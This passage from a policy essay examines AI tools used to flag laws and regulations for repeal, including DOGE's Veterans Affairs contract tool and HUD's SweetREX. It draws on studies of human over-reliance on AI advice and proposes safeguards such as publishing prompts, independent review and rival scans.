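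On 7 June 1993 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Souter called the misplaced quotation marks a simple scrivener's error and wrote "so we re-punctuate", according to the Los Angeles Times report *Bank Insurance Sales Survive Challenge* (1993). At the hearing in *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993), the government's lawyer said the Senate had found the marks confusing in 1916 and voted to delete them, and that nobody knew who had put them back. Murphy (1999) reports in *Insurance Provisions of Financial Services Modernization Bills in the 106th Congress* that the appeals court then upheld the Comptroller's ruling on where banks could sell insurance. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* now includes section 92 again, with a note about the Supreme Court's decision.

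The exception was missing from the Code for about 41 years, although it was the law throughout. By 1958 a House committee had received four expert opinions explaining the mistake, and Congress could have settled the question with a one-sentence law but never did. The omission caused little practical harm because the Comptroller kept publishing rules under section 92 and banks kept relying on them. A missing provision that protects tenants or patients might have no agency to keep applying it.

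The compilers of the Code have made other doubtful omissions. They once left out a section of an 1890 act, then restored it because courts disagreed about whether it was still in force, according to editorial notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. Congress can also turn an omission into a repeal. *An Act To repeal obsolete sections of the Revised Statutes* (1933) repealed a long list of sections that the Code had left out, identifying them only by number. If Congress had passed a similar act covering section 92 after 1952, it would have repealed the provision whose punctuation the Supreme Court later corrected.

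### How often people accept wrong AI advice

The experiment closest to legal review used debt cases from Los Angeles. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to check whether creditors had met the legal requirements for winning cases that debtors had not contested. In half the reviews, the students used an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the case file. The assistant kept a quotation only if it could find the same words in the original documents.

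Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster than unaided students. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but in a few cases they accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students had judged correctly. For example, they found 12 of 19 defects in the debtor's address, while unaided students found 13. They had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's own attorneys average about four.

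Physicians had more trouble with wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with AI help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the AI was wrong. They did so 92% of the time when the AI's answer had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. Citations also made physicians more willing to accept correct advice. The cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap.

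The two studies may differ because citations let readers check different things in each. A law student can compare a quoted payment date with the date in the complaint, but a medical reference can be real and relevant without settling the patient's case. A flag on an old law is closer to the medical example, because quoting the provision shows that it mentions a fax machine but not whether anyone still needs the provision.

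In the invented fax search described earlier, Program A wrongly flagged 60 sections. If reviewers resisted wrong advice 92% of the time, about five of those sections would reach the repeal bill. If they resisted it only 35% of the time, 39 would.

The design of the review also affects whether officials catch the AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. An official reviewing old laws can usually accept a flag with a click, but rejecting it means finding out who uses the provision.

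Training and scepticism seem to help people avoid over-relying on AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found participants from the US Military Academy less prone to over-reliance than the general public. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more did worse when its answer was wrong. There is less evidence about civilian officials. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot, when accurate, helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) describes a Turkish enforcement office that preferred an AI rent calculation to undisputed documents, but that is a single case.

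A model's stated confidence does little to help reviewers catch its errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on Indian contract law and measured how often each gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least nine out of ten. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. Meta AI often applied rules that had since been amended, while reporting an average confidence of 9.1.

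### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, sent the software engineer Sahil Lavingia to help the Department of Veterans Affairs decide which contracts to cancel. Lavingia started on 17 March and wrote an AI tool for the job the next day. ProPublica (2025), an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the list of contracts the tool had flagged.

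The tool used older OpenAI models and judged each contract from about its first 2,500 words. If a contract mentioned several sums, the model could pick the wrong one. The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Public databases held the correct figures, and the same value on a thousand contracts should have been an obvious warning.

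The model had instructions to spare "direct patient care" but no information about which contracts the law required or how the department worked. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "MUNCHABLE", including a core part of the department's purchasing system. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them. One was for maintaining a gene sequencer that researchers used to develop cancer treatments.

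Lavingia said that no contract ended "without human review" and that staff had corrected the wrong values. The department said its experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But many employees could not see who made the final decisions, so it is unclear how much the AI's flags contributed to any cancellation. Earlier that year, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. A reviewer could hardly investigate a wrong flag under those conditions. The department can sign a new contract when it discovers a mistake, but a legislature would have to pass a bill to restore a statute.

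### Many governments, one model

STARA can already search the federal code, federal regulations and the statutes of all fifty states, according to Stanford RegLab. Governments that share a tool save money and can learn from each other's corrections, but they also miss the same things.

Suppose ten states have the same tenant protection, and any tool has a 10% chance of missing it. If the states use ten unrelated tools, one state will miss it on average, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If they share a tool that reads the same wording in the same way, there is a 10% chance that all ten miss it. The average number of misses is the same, but when the shared tool misses the provision, no other state's list includes it, so officials can't find the gap by comparing lists.

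Errors cluster in practice. In the test on unemployment laws, about a third of STARA's misses came from two questions. Buying a different product may not help much, since several products can run on the same underlying model. Even the three chatbots that John and colleagues tested all struggled with amended statutes. Checking a language model's results against a keyword search is probably more useful than asking a similar model, because the two methods fail for different reasons.

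### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Giving reasons for each flag has the most direct experimental support, but the reasons can help or hurt. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong advice, while explanations that let people check the evidence could reduce that reliance. The reason for flagging a law as obsolete should therefore point to evidence outside the legal code, such as a record that the newspaper racks are gone. A tool could also give the best argument for keeping each provision. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw AI-written arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a proper test.

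Checking a random sample of unflagged provisions works better for finding a bad tool than for certifying a good one. In the invented fax example, Program B missed 86 of 200 rules in a code of 20,000 sections. A lawyer who read 500 unflagged sections, about 25 hours' work, would have an 89% chance of finding at least one missed rule. Program A missed only ten, and the same sample would probably turn up none. But finding none in 500 is still compatible with nearly 120 missed rules, which would put the program's recall at only about 62%. Lawyers are more likely to find missed rules if they sample provisions that the model nearly flagged. This checking matters most when a government plans to use the list as a keep list.

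Delaying the start of a repeal has worked when someone was assigned to look for mistakes. British officials found the four wrong entries in their list of EU laws in time for ministers to remove them, but Virginia's mistake was discovered only days before the repeal took effect.

Legislatures have long used savings provisions, and one kept American surveillance orders in effect after section 702 expired. They are less useful after a mistaken repeal. If Congress had really repealed the small-town insurance exception, a savings provision could have protected policies that banks had already sold, but the banks could not have sold new ones.

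A quick way to restore a law would help once someone has found a mistake. Virginia's special session and the British ministers' power to take laws off the list both worked. A legislature could create a standing procedure for restoring a repealed provision by a single vote, with no amendments allowed, so that nobody could attach an unrelated proposal. In Britain, cancelling a repeal does not by itself revive the old law, so Parliament would have to state in the new act that the old text is back in force.

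Governments could also suspend a provision for a trial period before repealing it. The provision would come back into force unless the legislature acted, so a mistaken suspension would not become permanent by default. The evidence for this approach is thin. Japan's 32 technology trials come closest, but they tested substitutes for human inspectors, not the effects of suspending a rule. A trial would also fail to show whether rarely needed rules still matter. If Britain had suspended its EU rules on investigating accidents at sea for a year, it would have learned nothing unless a serious accident had happened.

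## Who controls AI review, and what that control is worth

An AI review can read every law correctly and still produce a slanted repeal list, because people choose which laws the software searches, what counts as a reason for repeal, and what happens to a flagged provision that nobody has time to examine. The best record of how officials have made these choices concerns an AI tool called SweetREX. DOGE, the cost-cutting body behind the Veterans Affairs contract tool, offered it to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in 2025.

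### SweetREX at the housing department

DOGE named the tool after Christopher Sweet, who joined its team at HUD as a third-year student at the University of Chicago, according to WIRED. He worked there with Scott Langmack, who came from a property technology company. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* describes the freedom of information requests that produced Sweet and Langmack's instructions to HUD staff. Democracy Forward is a legal group that opposes the Trump administration, but the documents are government records.

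DOGE wanted to use the tool well beyond housing. The Washington Post obtained slides dated 1 July 2025 that describe a plan to run it on about 200,000 federal regulations, according to the Post report quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*. DOGE wanted to eliminate half of them by January 2026. A White House spokesperson said at the time that no single plan had been approved.

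The released guide and slides, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, describe software that fills a spreadsheet with one row for each section of the regulations. A language model reads the statutes behind each section and answers yes or no on whether a statute requires it. Even when it advises keeping a section, it may mark clauses to delete. Staff who run the housing programme enter their responses in the spreadsheet, lawyers review them, and the software drafts the legal notices. DOGE also planned for the software to sort public comments and draft the final rule.

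DOGE based the guide's nine criteria on *Loper Bright*, the ruling that ended courts' deference to agencies, and on an executive order from President Trump.

| | The tool looks for a regulation that | Type of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lacks a clear basis in the best reading of its statute | Legal |
| 2 | raises serious constitutional concerns | Legal |
| 3 | rests on an unlawful transfer of Congress's power to an agency | Legal |
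| 4 | settles a major issue without clear authority from Congress | Legal |
| 5 | seems to cost private parties more than the public gains | Policy |
| 6 | holds back innovation or economic development | Policy |
| 7 | puts undue burdens on small or private businesses | Policy |
| 8 | only repeats the statute | Textual |
| 9 | treats people differently by race | Legal and policy |

The guide describes criteria 5, 6 and 7 as high-level policy. Under criteria 1 and 8, the tool can flag a section either for going beyond its statute or for adding nothing to it. None of the nine criteria tests whether a regulation is obsolete. The guide instead asks staff to point out outdated requirements and rules for defunct programmes that the tool has missed, so DOGE automated the search for overreach but left staff to find obsolete law by hand.

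Under the guide, "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". An official who wanted to keep a section against the tool's advice had to write about three or four sentences on why it was essential, while deleting a section that the tool would keep required about one. Staff could mark a section as needing a substantial rewrite only "as a last resort". That limit is a poor fit for rules that technology has overtaken, because many of them need new wording.

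The slides project a 93% time saving, which matches a fall from 36 hours to 2.4 hours for each section. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* treats these as the hours needed to review public comments. They look more like totals for the whole process, because the slides also project fifteen times the output. The slides list ten hours for lawyers to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments without AI. That is about a third of a second per comment, or seven seconds if a regulation has 20 sections and the lawyers get ten hours for each.

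A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that this work often took weeks, even on rules the department wanted to issue quickly. If so, DOGE greatly underestimated how long the work takes without AI, and the possible saving would be larger than it claimed. Its estimate for working with AI is more worrying, because it gives a lawyer 12 minutes to deal with the software's analysis of those comments, which is hardly enough to check it.

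Thubron's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which summarises the Post's reporting, reports that HUD had run the tool on 1,083 sections in under two weeks. One HUD employee said it made several errors, and that in several places it reported that a regulation's drafters had misunderstood the law when the tool had misread the complex wording. Other employees told WIRED that the exercise was redundant. Nobody has published a count of the errors, so it is unclear how often the tool misread statutes.

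Nobody has traced a change in HUD's regulations to SweetREX. A source familiar with the released files told FedScoop that neither the files nor the Federal Register show whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule based on the tool's recommendations. HUD's public inventory of its AI uses does not list SweetREX, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions. But no American law requires an agency to disclose that it used AI to write or repeal a rule, so HUD could have repealed a rule because of SweetREX without saying so.

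### Where the choices are made

DOGE controlled the material given to the model. The software followed the citations printed with each regulation and fetched those statutes from the online United States Code. If a section's real authority came from a court ruling, or from a statute that the citation omitted, the model's input would not include that authority. The Code itself has also been incomplete, omitting a valid banking law for 41 years.

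DOGE also chose what to look for, and agencies can interpret a word like "outdated" broadly. In February 2025 the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing and property, issued a guide to reviewing agency policies. Democracy Forward reports that, under the guide, agencies were to use automation to remove or revise "outdated" rules, including any that the administration's executive orders might have affected. In this sense, a regulation can become outdated because an election brought in a president with different priorities, even if the regulation's purpose and the technology it governs have not changed.

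The prompt's wording gives its author further control. The slides mention more than 8,000 words of prompt engineering, while the nine published criteria come to fewer than 200 words, so the public has seen about 2% of the instructions. The next slide is titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance", and HUD withheld the rest of it. The threshold matters a great deal. Ho and colleagues nearly quadrupled their count of California's reports by using a looser search. DOGE had a target of 50% before the review began, and someone who can adjust the prompt can keep adjusting it until the list roughly meets the target.

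The order of the steps also favoured deletion. Staff saw the tool's recommendation before forming their own view, and the guide told them to consider deleting whole sections before looking at individual clauses. Staff who agreed to delete a section had no more analysis to do on it, but if they changed a recommendation, Langmack's team went over the change with them, "at times" with a lawyer present.

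Staff also recommended how to make the repeal. One option was a direct final rule, which, unlike a normal proposal, takes effect on a set date unless someone objects. The guide recommends this faster route for "removal of clearly obsolete provisions", among other routine changes. Labeling a provision "obsolete" therefore also gives the public less chance to challenge that label. The software drafted the public notices using the explanations that staff had typed into the spreadsheet, so a one-sentence reason for deletion could become the basis of the official justification.

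DOGE's team could see the prompts and the results for every programme, while HUD's staff received the spreadsheets for their own programmes. The public has seen only an example or two from the spreadsheets. HUD withheld more than 100 documents that Democracy Forward had requested, giving reasons such as "draft of AI prompt" and "deliberative AI input".

### One scan, two repeal lists

The default is easy to overlook because it does not affect the scan. Suppose a tool scans five housing rules, and the reviewer has time to look into two of the flags.

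| Rule | Tool's advice | Reviewer's response | If deletion is the default | If keeping is the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders must fax a form | Delete | Agrees | Repealed | Repealed |
| Landlords must post eviction notices on paper | Delete | Objects, with reasons | Kept | Kept |
| Owners must keep boiler records for ten years | Delete | No time to check | Repealed | Kept |
| Tenants may appeal a rent decision | Delete | No time to check | Repealed | Kept |
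| The agency must publish income limits | Keep | None | Kept | Kept |

The first default repeals three rules and the second repeals one, although the tool and the reviewer did the same thing in both cases. The two lists differ only in the rules that nobody checked. Control over the default therefore matters only if reviewers leave some flags unchecked, and it matters a great deal if they are in a hurry.

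If the tool had flagged half of HUD's 1,083 sections, in line with DOGE's target, staff would have had about 540 flags to review. Suppose they properly examined 180 and agreed with half. If the default were deletion, HUD would repeal 450 sections (the 90 that staff confirmed and the 360 they never reached), compared with 90 if the default were to keep unreviewed sections.

HUD's process had some protection against this, because the leaders and lawyers of each programme had to mark their review of a section as complete. It is unclear whether DOGE would have treated a blank cell as agreement. Even when staff did examine a section, an unsure official might have favoured removing it because that required less written justification than keeping it.

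Keeping everything by default is not neutral either, since some of the 360 unexamined sections would be obsolete and would stay in force. A sensible default would depend on the type of provision. A reporting duty whose last due date has passed can be repealed unless someone objects, while a tenant's right of appeal should stay until someone makes a case against it.

### Who gains

The executive branch has the most to gain from controlling AI review, because an agency that repeals a regulation can weaken the statute behind it without a vote in Congress. Criteria 5, 6 and 7 let officials reconsider a regulation's costs after Congress has decided that the subject needs regulating. State legislators sometimes use sunset reviews to bargain with a governor's agencies, but a governor who controls the only complete scan of the rules can bring his own list of rules to repeal.

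Courts limit this power, since judges don't have to defer to SweetREX's reading of a statute. The former Labor Department official thought a language model could not feasibly make reasoned judgements from *Loper Bright*, which describes only vaguely how Congress can give agencies discretion. DOGE told agencies in its slides that the tool's "evidence-backed flags" would protect them in court. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) reports the opposite concern, that decisions made with AI may be harder to explain and defend. But a court can overturn a repeal only if somebody sues, and the case may take years.

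The practice is spreading beyond HUD. Langmack's LinkedIn profile now lists his job as executive director of deregulation AI at the White House budget office, which oversees every agency's rules. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents, and agencies will probably keep using language models after this administration ends. A later president could keep the software and change the criteria, perhaps to find regulations that are weaker than their statutes allow, so people who like the present results might not trust their opponents with the same tool.

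Vendors gain influence less visibly. The government usually buys AI as an ordinary commercial product. Goodwin and Salem argue on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, that the rules for such purchases are badly suited to making a vendor disclose its training data, model weights or audit logs. They conclude that an agency generally cannot buy a model this way, use it to make rules and still obey the law on rulemaking. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that supports regulation, also sees a conflict between open rulemaking and quick commercial purchases.

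There is little evidence that vendors shape repeal lists. DOGE's own staff developed SweetREX and made the choices in its guide. Still, a company such as Vulcan Technologies, which won Virginia's pilot contract, has a better product to advertise if its software finds a lot to cut, and a customer who cannot inspect the system will find it hard to tell whether it searched thoroughly or flagged too much.

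Organised interests can use AI review too. Bloomberg Government's *NY Business Group Pushing AI Effort To Scrub Old Regulatory Laws* (2025) reported that the Business Council of New York State was backing an effort to use AI to clean up thousands of laws that it considers outdated and unfriendly to business. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, agreed to introduce a bill. He and the council made their case in a newspaper commentary, *Steamboats and telegraphs?*, where they explained that Bores had worked with former Stanford researchers to process all of New York's laws. Their examples include a law requiring many international money transfers to travel by steamboat, rules for telegraph companies, and a labour law requiring chairs in many lifts.

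Repealing the steamboat rules would probably harm nobody. The case for repealing the rules about chairs is less clear, because a rule that looks absurd to a building's owner may still matter to somebody who works in the lift, and reading the code cannot settle whether such people exist. The Business Council can benefit from the scan without influencing it, simply by helping to choose which results go into a bill. It has much more reason to promote repealing a burden on its members than updating an outdated protection for their workers.

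The legislature seems to have narrowed the bill. As introduced, it changed more than 20 areas of law, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. It removed references to telegraphs and to the Grand Army of the Republic, an organisation of Civil War veterans, and made some wording gender-neutral. The title of the New York State Assembly's amended version, *An Act to repeal certain provisions of the general business law*, names only seven bodies of law, though the labour law is still among them. The reason for the cuts is unclear, but legislators may simply have wanted a bill that was easier to check.

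### Cheap search for everyone else

The same New York bill is also good evidence for the opposite view of AI review. One member of the Assembly scanned the state's entire law, a job that used to require a body like Britain's Law Commissions and years of work. Most state legislators have few staff, while the agencies they oversee have whole legal departments, so a search that takes little labor should help the legislators more.

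Outside groups are also building tools. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which brings lawsuits against government regulation, used AI to link every part of the federal regulations, which fill more than 190,000 pages in 245 volumes, to the statute behind it. Anyone can explore the links on the foundation's website, according to a post on Notice & Comment. The foundation chose the subject because it thinks Congress hands too much power to agencies, but a group that wants stricter regulation could use the same links to find statutes that agencies have barely carried out. Stanford's researchers have published their lists of federal crimes and reporting duties, which both parties can use.

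Individuals can also use AI to build tools for reviewing regulations. The White House budget office publishes its reviews of regulations on a website with no convenient way to download the data. *reginfo-tools* (Marcum, 2026) describes free programs that search the site and collect its documents. Marcum, who used to work in the office that runs the site, wrote them with help from two AI models. One program can list every federal form that agencies discontinued in 2025, and it splits large searches by month to get around the site's limit of 1,000 results. This helps outsiders find out what an administration has quietly dropped. But Marcum had to guide the models with his own knowledge of how the site works, so someone without that knowledge could not have written the programs as easily.

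Cheap search therefore reduces governments' advantage in knowing what the text says. But departments still know facts that don't appear in any code, and only they can amend their regulations. An opposition party that found 50 harmful deletions on HUD's list could publicise them and file comments, but could not stop the department from proceeding. It would also need to see the list before the repeals took effect.

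### What could check the person running the review

Publishing the prompts and outputs would help most, because outsiders could then rerun the scan and find misread statutes. Tori Noble, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told WIRED that access to prompts is the best way to tell what officials are using these tools for. But agencies may refuse to release them, as HUD did, citing an exemption that protects the frank exchange of views among officials before a decision. Harper, who works on government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, says HUD had no apparent guidance or precedent for extending this exemption to AI prompts. She adds that agencies may release such material even when the exemption covers it.

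Agencies have a reasonable case for keeping some of their AI use private. Mark Fagan, who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, thinks agencies should generally say when they use AI to assess policy, but he told WIRED that some uses are like looking something up on Google, and that much of refining a prompt is deliberative. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replies that "computers are not entitled to candor". A workable rule would protect what officials write to each other but require the agency to publish the final run's inputs and full results on the day it proposes a repeal. The agency should also publish the model's version, the statutes it processed and the threshold, since no one could reproduce HUD's results from the nine criteria alone. It should say how many earlier versions of the prompt it tried, because otherwise it could keep testing until it got the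 list it wanted.

Legislators would need to put the duty to publish prompts in a statute, because an administration that wants to hide its prompts can repeal its own rules. Goodwin and Salem describe how the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's purchasing guidance, which required vendors to supply documentation for some uses of AI. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reports that President Trump cancelled his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day in office.

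An independent review body would address a different weakness, the influence that the software's operators have over its review. At HUD, Langmack's team supplied the tool, set the default and went over staff's changes with them. According to Public Citizen, SweetREX could handle every step from choosing a regulation to drafting the final rule, with human approval at the agency's discretion. A separate body could write the criteria, test a sample of flagged and unflagged sections, and decide disputes between staff and the software's operators. Britain's Law Commissions are the nearest model, but their unfinished repeal bill shows that an independent body can produce a trustworthy list and still fail to get it enacted.

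In the United States, the Government Accountability Office is better suited to this work than an agency's inspector general, because it answers to Congress, while a president can dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did in 2025. The GAO cannot make agencies follow its advice, as its long record on the neglected ten-year reviews shows. It also should not settle criteria 5, 6 and 7, because elected officials should decide whether a regulation is worth its costs. An expert body that made that decision would lose the reputation for neutrality that makes its other findings useful.

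Rival scans are cheap enough that a legislature could pay for one on behalf of the minority party whenever the executive proposes a large batch of repeals. Each side would use its own definitions and publish its list. A provision on both lists is probably safe to repeal, and one on a single list deserves a closer look. Reporters and legislators may not know which of two long lists to believe, though, so somebody still has to read the disputed sections.

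Lawmakers could vote separately on the contested items in a bulk repeal bill. San Francisco's supervisors came close to this when they restored several reports by amendment, but they still had to accept or reject the rest of the bill as a whole. A legislature could adopt a rule that removes any item from the bulk bill if, say, a tenth of the members ask, and requires a separate vote on it within a fixed time. Without that deadline, a lobby could save an obsolete rule by getting a few friendly members to move it out of the bill and into a committee that never considers it.

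Regulations don't go to a floor vote, but agencies could follow the same principle. They could send contested sections through the ordinary process, with public comments and a written reply, and use direct final rules only for sections on which the software, the programme's staff and the independent reviewers all agree. That would take longer than the 2.4 hours per section in DOGE's slides, but the extra time would be short for rules like the hypothetical fax form, because hardly anyone would object.
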